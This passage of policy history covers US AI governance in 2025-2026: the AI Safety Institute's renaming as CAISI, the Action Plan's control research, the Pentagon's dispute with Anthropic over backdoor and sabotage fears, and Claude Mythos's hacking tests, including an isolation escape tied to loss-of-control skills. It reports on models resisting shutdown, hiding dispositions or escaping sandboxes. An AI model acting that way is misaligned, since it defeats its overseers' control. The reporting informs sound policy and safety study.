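The institute that Biden's commerce secretary had set up to test AI models was the part of the government most exposed to the change in policy. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit, and later joined Anthropic. She had come to the institute from Biden's White House, where she worked on economic policy. People with that background often leave after a change of president, so her departure is weak evidence that the administration punished anyone for a view about AI. The week she left, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the plans, that the American delegation to Paris would not include the institute's technical staff.

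The institute's remaining employees then faced the administration's planned layoffs of probationary staff. According to news reports, the plan was to cut about 500 people across NIST, including people who worked on subsidies for chip factories, so views about AI were unlikely to be the reason for the layoffs.

The institute's paperwork provides better evidence of political pressure. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent a new research agreement to the outside scientists who worked with the institute. The previous version had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them. NIST dropped all three terms from the new version and asked the scientists to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", in order to enable "human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

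The phrase "human flourishing" appeared in the Republican platform in July 2024. Trump's January 2025 order listed it beside economic competitiveness, and within two months NIST had added it to a technical agreement between scientists. In the same edit, NIST removed "AI safety", the term for preventing AI accidents, and the term for treating racial groups equally. This is the clearest case in this period of an agency treating "AI safety" as a politically charged phrase. However, the edit changed only the agreement's wording, and outside scientists could continue running the same tests.

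On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His reason, given in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He added that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

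Lutnick's description of the institute is strange, because the institute could not censor anyone or block a product, and its agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary. His complaint makes more sense as a statement about what "safety" had come to mean to Republicans by mid-2025.

The tasks listed below his statement look much more like the institute's earlier work. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would look for security weaknesses in AI systems, write voluntary standards with industry, and work with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods. It would also be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing, the role Biden's memorandum had given the institute eight months earlier. NIST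 (2025) confirmed that CAISI would stay inside the agency.

CAISI's two less familiar tasks were to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. Lutnick also narrowed the tests to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

The word "demonstrable" recalls the unease about hypothetical risks that Kaushik attributed to NIST's scientists. All three of Lutnick's examples are forms of misuse, but he introduced them with "such as", so a researcher could still argue that resistance to shutdown belonged on the list once someone had demonstrated it in a laboratory. A colleague who tested models for knowledge of nerve agents could point to the text without having to make such an argument.

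CAISI's instructions went further for foreign systems, where its staff were to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". Checking whether a Chinese model conceals something takes much the same skill as checking an American one, so CAISI had a use for some expertise relevant to loss of control, as part of counterintelligence.

Observers disagreed about how much the renaming of the AI Safety Institute changed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the new name as another sign that the administration put innovation first, but noted that work on system safety and vulnerabilities would continue. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School,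 thought the new name marked a choice between two visions of AI governance, one emphasizing long-term risk and public accountability and the other putting innovation, speed and competitiveness first.

MacKenzie's account is more accurate on misuse, since the tests for cyberattacks and weapons continued with little change. Carvao is more accurate on loss of control, which had been an explicit concern of the order that gave the institute much of its work. It was no longer named, though an employee might interpret a broader phrase to include it. MacKenzie also worked for an advocacy group that needed the administration's cooperation, which was a reason to emphasize continuity.

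### What the Action Plan kept

In July 2025 the White House published the plan Trump had ordered in January, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), under the names of Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. In the introduction, they compared AI to the space race, called Biden's AI measures "dangerous actions", and promised to "reject radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape". On the next page they promised to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

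Some recommendations in America's AI Action Plan continued the political argument. The plan recommended that NIST delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, and that federal agencies buy language models only from developers who kept them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also recommended that CAISI test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". "Alignment" here meant agreement with a political party, whereas AI safety researchers use the word for the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intended.

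Other parts of the plan could have come from a safety organization. One section concerns interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Control, as safety researchers use the word, means preventing a system from doing harm even if it is trying to get around the people supervising it. Robustness is the ability to withstand inputs designed to make the system fail.

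The White House gave a military reason for this work. It conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. That makes a system's behaviour hard to predict, and it is difficult to use an unpredictable system in defense, where lives depend on it. The plan therefore recommends:

- a technology programme on interpretability, control systems and robustness, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation
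- priority for the same subjects in the government's next strategy for AI research
- a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security weaknesses

A researcher worried about loss of control would start from the same facts and reason that if nobody can explain or predict what a model does, nobody can be sure it will shut down when told to. The White House concluded instead that the military would get less use out of AI, but it recommended much of the same research. The plan never mentions AGI or loss of control, and it doesn't define "control", so DARPA could run the programme either as an investigation of models that resist their operators or as an ordinary reliability project.

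The recommendations on testing are more specific. CAISI would lead evaluations of the most advanced American models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The White House reasoned that foreign adversaries' models will soon be able to do whatever American models can do today, so testing American models gives early warning of those threats. It also wanted CAISI and the security agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, and intelligence agencies to collect information on advanced AI projects abroad.

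The White House was willing to go beyond voluntary testing and impose a safety rule when the danger was a person with a pathogen. Its plan proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and check customers, and it called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

These items were unfunded recommendations, so agencies would have to find the money in their own budgets or ask Congress for it. The plan did give programme managers permission to propose research on control, which was useful after agencies had spent six months guessing what the White House would allow.

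Dean Ball, who had argued for separating catastrophic risk from the rest of Biden's agenda, joined the White House science office in the spring of 2025 and helped draft the plan. The plan seems to follow his advice. It removes diversity, misinformation and climate from the government's idea of AI risk and keeps evaluations, biosecurity and control.

Safety advocates were pleased with that part. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, welcomed the passages on interpretability, control and evaluation, and thought giving the government the expertise to guard against such risks should be a priority for both parties. CSET, the Georgetown think tank that had lent Ben Buchanan to the Biden White House, listed the research on control among the plan's main features and did not criticize it.

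Americans for Responsible Innovation described the investment in interpretability and control as the core of the plan. It saw bipartisan consensus in many provisions but warned that two could deepen partisan divisions. The requirement for "objective" models might alienate Democrats worried about misinformation and bias, and the proposal to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws might alienate Republicans who valued the states' independence.

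*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, praised the ambition of the Trump administration's plan but found "high-stakes gaps" in it, starting with interpretability and model behaviour. The article called it unsettling that even the designers of advanced AI don't fully understand it, and quoted Anthropic on the point. So in July 2025 a conservative publication could still cite Anthropic and ask the administration to do more about unpredictable AI. The vocabulary of AI safety was already quite partisan by then, but the substance was much less so.

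An official who read the plan closely could see the advantage of retitling a proposal to study "AI safety" as "control and robustness for defense applications." NIST had just removed the first term from its agreements, and the new title would quote the White House. The retitled proposal might get funding, but it would lose part of the warning. A reader would learn that the system could be unreliable in battle but might never learn that it could resist being switched off.

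### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In the autumn of 2025, Sacks claimed that public distrust of AI was the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruist billionaires with $1 billion behind it (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). The donors in this account included Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz. The name recalls President Eisenhower's warning about a "military-industrial complex" and similarly suggests that people whose income depends on a threat will exaggerate it.

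In the full argument, wealthy donors pay organizations to frighten the public about AI. Frightened voters and politicians then demand regulation, which large AI companies can afford to comply with but start-ups cannot. The regulation slows American AI while China carries on, and the United States loses the race. By this reasoning, anyone who spreads the fear is helping the biggest companies and a foreign rival, perhaps unknowingly.

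Sacks has good evidence that the money exists, since Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy funded fellowships and gave grants to RAND. It's reasonable to want to know who funds an organization that advises the government on AI.

Roytburg has much less evidence that the money caused the distrust. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022, the same month that ChatGPT appeared, so he could have paid for very little of the debate that followed. Much of the documented spending went to fellowships, think tanks and research, which most voters never encounter. People also have their own reasons to dislike AI, including the threats to jobs, privacy and the economy that Roytburg mentions.

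In an Ipsos poll that Stanford University published in its *AI Index* for 2025, 83% of people in China thought that AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. Sacks's theory predicts this gap. But the figure was also low in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%), and Moskovitz's grants to Washington think tanks are unlikely to have shaped public opinion there. Something common to rich Western countries would explain the pattern better.

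Anthropic was the main target of the accusation of regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape the rules for their own benefit. In October 2025 Sacks wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and held it responsible for a wave of state AI laws. In a reply that month, Amodei pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, the opposite of what a company hoping to burden start-ups would want.

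Biden's order raises the same difficulty for Sacks, because only the richest developers could reach its reporting threshold. Sacks could answer that regulators can lower a threshold later, and that a reputation for caution may win a company customers from its rivals even under a law that costs it money. Those suspicions are reasonable, but they concern what Anthropic might gain in future, and the rules it actually supported applied to Anthropic and its largest competitors.

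By January 2026 Sacks's main argument was about China. He equated demands for more safety infrastructure with giving up the race for AI dominance, according to Fortune (2026). This is the hardest part of his case to dismiss, because if one country imposes a burdensome precaution and its rival does not, the rival may catch up, and the world may end up with a less careful leader and no less danger. The argument is strong against rules that delay American models but weak against research on controlling AI, and Sacks had put his own name to a plan that presents such research as a way to make AI more useful to the military. China also regulates its own companies. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before release, though the assessment largely covers political content.

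Critics in turn questioned Sacks's own interests. A long New York Times profile in November 2025 suggested that some of his White House decisions, such as sharing AI technology with the United Arab Emirates, might have benefited him and others more than the country. emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025) highlighted the profile's quotation from Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, who called Sacks a quintessential example of ethical conflicts. Sacks's spokesperson replied that Sacks "wants the entire American tech stack to win". Hostility to Sacks thus extended beyond Democrats and effective altruists to Trump's own side. Bannon's attack has the same weakness as Sacks's attack on the donors, because someone with investments in AI can still be right about China.

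The theory changed the risks officials faced when they warned of AI catastrophe. Vance had treated concern about safety as misplaced emphasis, which an official could correct by talking about something else, but Sacks treated it as something donors had paid for. An Army officer who had never taken a grant or worked for an AI company could truthfully deny any connection to those donors. But much of the research on loss of control comes from AI companies and from nonprofits that the donors support, so the officer's sources would still be connected to them.

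## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025, the month the White House published its Action Plan, the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Its officials knew what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei had talked publicly about the dangers of AI for years, and the department's security agency spent 18 months vetting the company before clearing it for classified projects. Less than eight months after the agreement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

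Everyone in the Pentagon could see that the government had punished a company known for AI safety. The reason is less clear, and two federal courts disagree about whether it was Anthropic's views, its public criticism or its refusal to accept a contract term.

### Two limits on Claude

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use were looser for the military than for ordinary customers, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon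 to keep to these terms because it could not enforce them technically or see what military users asked Claude to do.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for three million military and civilian staff. It asked Anthropic to remove every limit on Claude's use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two. Amodei argued about these by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March.

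Amodei objected to surveillance because AI makes it possible to monitor Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not rule out much. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could have grave consequences. Neither objection was about loss of control. The one about weapons comes closer, since nobody may be able to correct an unsupervised weapon in time, but Amodei was worried that Claude would make errors, not that it would resist its operators.

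The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the dispute was mainly about who would decide how the military used Claude, since the two sides hardly disagreed about the uses themselves.

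The department's position on that question was reasonable. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* to a critical supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Contracts need interpretation, and someone would have to decide during a crisis whether an operation counted as mass surveillance. Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders saying at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. A military official would understandably find that unacceptable. But if the department had no interest in either use, it could have written that into the contract without giving up much, or bought from someone else.

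### The January memorandum

On 9 January 2026, in the middle of these talks, Hegseth sent senior Pentagon leaders a strategy for making the military an "AI-first" force. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued it as a six-page memorandum. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told them to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment" because, he wrote, the risks of moving too slowly were greater.

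Hegseth didn't define "alignment". In a memorandum about AI, the word would naturally have the meaning researchers give it, which is whether a system pursues its designers' goals. But the surrounding passage is about how fast offices adopt new tools, so he may have meant coordination between offices. On either reading, the sentence would make it harder for a test engineer to delay a model because it behaved oddly.

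Hegseth's instructions called for the military to be able to use the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials had to remove "blockers", and set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not written into law. He told staff to approach "risk tradeoffs" as if the country were at war. He also ordered a budget review of military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI.

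One argument for moving quickly is that a military that takes two years to approve a model will fight with an obsolete one, and that slow testing also leads to casualties if an enemy adapts faster. Hegseth said his approach followed the Action Plan, but his memorandum left out the plan's research on interpretability and control. An officer proposing such research could still cite the White House, but not the secretary of defense.

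Hegseth dealt with contract terms like Anthropic's under a separate heading, "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He first banned diversity programmes and "social ideology" from the department. He then rejected models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restricted lawful military uses, and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Limits on autonomous weapons have nothing to do with diversity training, but Hegseth put them in the same paragraph, much as Vance had moved from safety rules to pictures of George Washington. As a result, the dispute over a contract clause began to look ideological.

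### From contract terms to ideology

Hegseth was more conciliatory in person. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would impose a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier threatens national security, which restricts government use of its products. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that the company is both dangerous and indispensable.

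Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth posted his own statement a little over an hour later. He described the contractual demand accurately enough, as access for every lawful purpose, then attributed Anthropic's refusal to a belief system. He wrote that the company had "cloaked" itself in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", which he also called "defective altruism", and had put "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives". He called its stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles" and said the military would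 move to "a better and more patriotic service".

This was a poor explanation of the two limits. Anthropic's leaders do not call themselves effective altruists, and people unconnected to the movement objected to the department's conduct. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians. Dean Ball, who had helped draft Trump's Action Plan, joined another brief.

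Michael wrote the official justification, a four-page memo dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. The memo is calmer than the post and doesn't rely on effective altruism, but half of it concerns how Anthropic conducted itself. Michael wrote that the risk rose in steps. Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, and then asked for "an approval role" in operations. It then used the talks for public relations, "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, its leaders "questioned" how the military had used Claude in an active operation. The last two steps are things Anthropic said, or that Michael believed it had said.

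Two days later, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here." He is unlikely to have written that to someone he considered a saboteur.

### Could Anthropic sabotage Claude?

The department's security argument still deserves to be taken seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas put it best in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic uses a written "constitution" of principles to train its values into Claude, and says it builds in restrictions on what the model will do. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. The disagreement about a military operation overseas then left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

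A commander who plans around a model has to know that it will work. That is hard to establish when the supplier has publicly called some military uses wrong and may have changed the model in its latest version. Nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave, so testers can only try it on a sample of tasks and hope that the sample covers whatever the supplier may have changed. Michael described such a model as a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with "hidden biases or backdoors".

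Anthropic replied that it could not do most of what Michael feared, because it could not alter a model or shut it down once it was running on the military's systems. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test it first. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government's lawyers kept citing, came from the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the overseas operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

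The department gave up part of its case in response. In a court declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger in new versions, and the government's lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". The remaining concern was that Anthropic could poison an update, which any AI supplier could do. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' models, but argued that Anthropic was different because the department could no longer trust it.

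Distrust is a good reason to choose another supplier. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May that the department could simply not buy a model that failed to meet its needs. The department answered that Claude might still reach it inside other contractors' products, which is a fair point about weapons and intelligence systems. But a fear of sabotage does not explain measures as broad as Hegseth's post, which forbade every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic, or Trump's post, which covered even civilian agencies such as the one that regulates housing finance.

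The security argument also relies on a claim AI safety researchers have made for years, that training can leave a model with dispositions that tests fail to reveal. In January, Hegseth had asked the military to accept this risk for the sake of speed, if he meant the word as researchers do. In March his department considered the risk unacceptable because the hidden aim might be Anthropic's. An official worried about loss of control could use much of Michael's reasoning without assuming a hostile party, because a model can acquire a goal that nobody intended.

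### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) identified the laws as section 3252 of the code on the armed forces and section 4713 of the code on public contracts.

The wording of the laws partly explains why the rulings differ. Under section 3252, a supply-chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. An American company with a stubborn negotiating position fits the second definition much more easily.

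In the section 3252 case, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She read the law as aimed at covert sabotage, not at a company that openly argues about contract terms. She found that Hegseth had skipped required steps, including a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism.

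In April the D.C. Circuit, which was hearing the challenge to the section 4713 designation, refused to suspend it while the case went on, citing an active military conflict. After Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, the government told the appeals court that her decision did not help Anthropic there because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude. On free speech, he held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential, and that the exclusion was "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology".

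In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words describe a narrower kind of threat. That may matter a good deal to government contractors, but the disagreement about speech is more important for officials.

The sequence of events supports Katsas, because the department gave Anthropic contracts and clearances while Amodei was publicly calling for AI regulation, and acted against the company only when it refused the clause. But the government's own statements support Lin. Michael listed hostile press statements among the reasons for his finding, and Hegseth and Trump attacked the company's rhetoric and politics on the day they announced the punishment. Government lawyers also told Lin that the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed,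 which suggests that signing the clause would not have ended the dispute.

Most likely, the refusal caused the break and the public criticism made the punishment far harsher than an ordinary cancelled contract. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei theorized that the administration disliked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, not supporting Trump, and keeping its limits. The files that the department gave the court included his January essay about a sudden arrival of 50 million geniuses, but Lin cited it for its passages on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Neither court found that the government had punished anyone for predicting that people could lose control of AI.

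After the appeals ruling, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The section 4713 designation stands unless the court agrees to rehear the case.

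### What officials could learn from it

Civilian agencies reacted to Trump's post within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Claude the same day and said it stood with the president against "attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security". Someone at the State Department told colleagues "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude that Saturday. These officials had a presidential order to follow, so their speed is weak evidence of what they believed. But anyone who had recommended Claude a month earlier now had to help remove it, and could see how quickly a supplier's politics had come to affect purchasing.

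The signal was less consistent than the posts suggest. By April, agencies were preparing to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, despite the designation. Some officers treated the affair as a supply problem, a concern that doesn't depend on any view of effective altruism. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and combatant commanders began calling small AI companies. A Pentagon technologist told him that the department had realised how heavily it depended on one provider.

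People with Anthropic on their CVs had the most reason for concern. Hegseth had linked the company to a movement and all but called its position un-American, and his department raised the theme again in September. A manager who had read his post might hesitate to put a former Anthropic employee on a sensitive project, whatever that person thought about AI. This would be a penalty for association. It is a reasonable inference from the post, but the court record contains no documented example.

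Officers without such a connection faced a subtler difficulty. If they reported that a language model was too unreliable to choose targets, they were making Amodei's argument, and after February a hostile superior could recognise it as his. Their best protection was probably to quote Parnell's statement that the department did not want weapons operating without human involvement. Officers who warned that a model might evade its operators had no such statement to quote, and they had to explain away Hegseth's sentence about "imperfect alignment".

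Lin's ruling would not help either of them much. She applied the strict test that protects members of the public from retaliation, and noted that the government can restrict its own employees' speech more than the public's. An officer who made the same public statement as Amodei would have weaker legal protection.

### The officers Hegseth dismissed

Military officers had another reason to be careful. By June 2026 Hegseth had fired more than two dozen senior officers and intervened in promotions in several branches, according to *Insiders sound alarm as Pentagon loyalty purge goes off the rails* (2026), Raw Story's summary of a CNN investigation. Fifteen current and former Pentagon officials told CNN that the firings had less to do with performance than with loyalty, or the appearance of it. The most prominent officer fired was General Randy George, the Army chief of staff. Hegseth and Trump's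 allies had distrusted him from the start, partly because he had been a military aide to Lloyd Austin, Biden's defense secretary, though the aide's job was apolitical.

When members of Congress asked for reasons, Hegseth declined to give specifics. He said it was very difficult to change the department's culture "with the same officers that were there".

None of the reported reasons for these dismissals concerns AI. In George's case, the evidence suggests he was dismissed because of the administration he had served under. If so, staying quiet about AI would not have protected him.

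One earlier dismissal may have been a response to a report's content. In August 2025 Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Associated Press reported that, two months earlier, the agency's preliminary assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had destroyed the sites. The Pentagon did not explain the removal in any detail, so the connection is an inference from the timing. An intelligence analyst drafting an unwelcome estimate about AI would find Kruse's removal more worrying than George's, because it suggests that a senior officer could be fired for a finding alone.

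### Officers who spoke about AI

Most officers who have spoken publicly about AI risk since 2025 were retired. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, sided with Anthropic in February 2026. According to the Associated Press, he called the company's two limits reasonable and thought language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons. His opinion carries weight because he had been on the other side of a similar argument in 2018, when Google employees protested against their company's work on Maven.

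In March a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and former defense secretary Leon Panetta backed another. There is no report of reprisals against any of them. But their experience is a poor guide to what a colonel who wants to become a general would risk by warning of AI catastrophe, because they were taking part in a dispute about a supplier and no promotion board will review their records again.

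Serving officers have said much less publicly. Some may be afraid to speak, but they also need clearance to publish on many subjects, and plenty of them may think the danger is remote. The Pentagon's own publications use careful language. At the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano begin *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* with Michael's call for rapid adoption of AI and argue that it amounts to "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority". They ask who decides once commanders rely on AI, but in their opening argument they neither predict a catastrophe nor mention Anthropic.

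## April to July 2026: model testing returns and its directors leave

On 7 April 2026, about a month after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company announced a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The administration had dismissed worries about AI safety a year earlier, but its officials were soon planning to examine new models before release. Later that month the Commerce Department picked a former Anthropic researcher to run CAISI, its AI testing office, and then gave the job to someone else. The researcher's past job at Anthropic apparently counted against them.

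### What Mythos could do

Anthropic called the model Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's security team tested it. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, asked Mythos to find a security flaw, and left it to work. Mythos read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It then wrote either a bug report with a demonstration attack or a note that it had found nothing. Another copy of Mythos checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

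The oldest flaw it found was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When OpenBSD sends data to another computer, that computer confirms which range of bytes it has received. OpenBSD checked where the range ended but not where it began, so an attacker could crash it by supplying a starting number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed. Reviewers had missed this for 27 years. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000.

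To take over a machine, an attacker also needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. Carlini and colleagues had not trained Mythos specifically for this work and attributed its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which suggests that other companies' models would acquire it too.

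Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, and outsiders could not check most of the findings because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided a better check. Mythos solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. Taking over AISI's simulated company network requires 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a person. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos took over the whole network in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. These test networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started with a foothold inside, so a well-guarded bank would be harder to take over.

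Sceptics thought the alarm about Mythos was excessive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites their point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. That suggests Mythos was not unique, but it gives a government more reason to worry, since two companies would then have such a model.

The results also bear on loss of control. To copy itself to outside servers, an AI agent must first escape the environment where its developers run it, and one exploit that Mythos wrote escaped both layers of isolation around a web browser. In February, Bengio and colleagues had judged that AI could not yet cause a loss of control, partly because it failed at long tasks, but a 32-step attack is a fairly long task. Because testers had told Mythos to attack these systems, an official could cite the tests as evidence that models were gaining the skills needed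 to cause a loss of control, but not that they would use those skills against their operators.

### Who in the administration listened

Anthropic gave Mythos only to a limited group of companies and software developers, so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, he raised this concern with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who was receptive and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Wiles was a political strategist who had not usually dealt with AI policy, and Bessent had no formal responsibility for testing models.

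That probably helped them. Sacks had attributed concern about AI to effective altruist money, and that explanation was hard to apply to a Treasury secretary asking about banks. One of Axios's sources described Bessent as "a sober actor" whom the private sector trusted. Another contrasted him with Hegseth, who had publicly expressed disdain for Anthropic.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, went further and used the model. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May that the agency was using it to search Microsoft products for flaws. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so part of the department was relying on Anthropic, which the defense secretary had declared a risk. Other officials were trying to help agencies get around the designation while their colleagues worked to phase out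 Anthropic's models.

The White House even became more cautious than Anthropic about who should have Mythos. When Anthropic proposed expanding access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. It also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both these companies and its government customers, which Anthropic denied.

Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, joked that the "doomer industrial complex" now included a growing number of Trump's own officials. The joke was misleading about what those officials feared. Bessent and the NSA were worried about hackers and foreign governments having a powerful tool. They had accepted much of Anthropic's argument about cyberattacks without adopting the belief that made "doomer" an insult.

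### How testing came back

Platformer's column quoted a New York Times report that the administration was discussing an executive order to set up a working group of officials and technology executives. One option was a formal government review of new models. On 5 May, as the discussions went on, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test their models before release.

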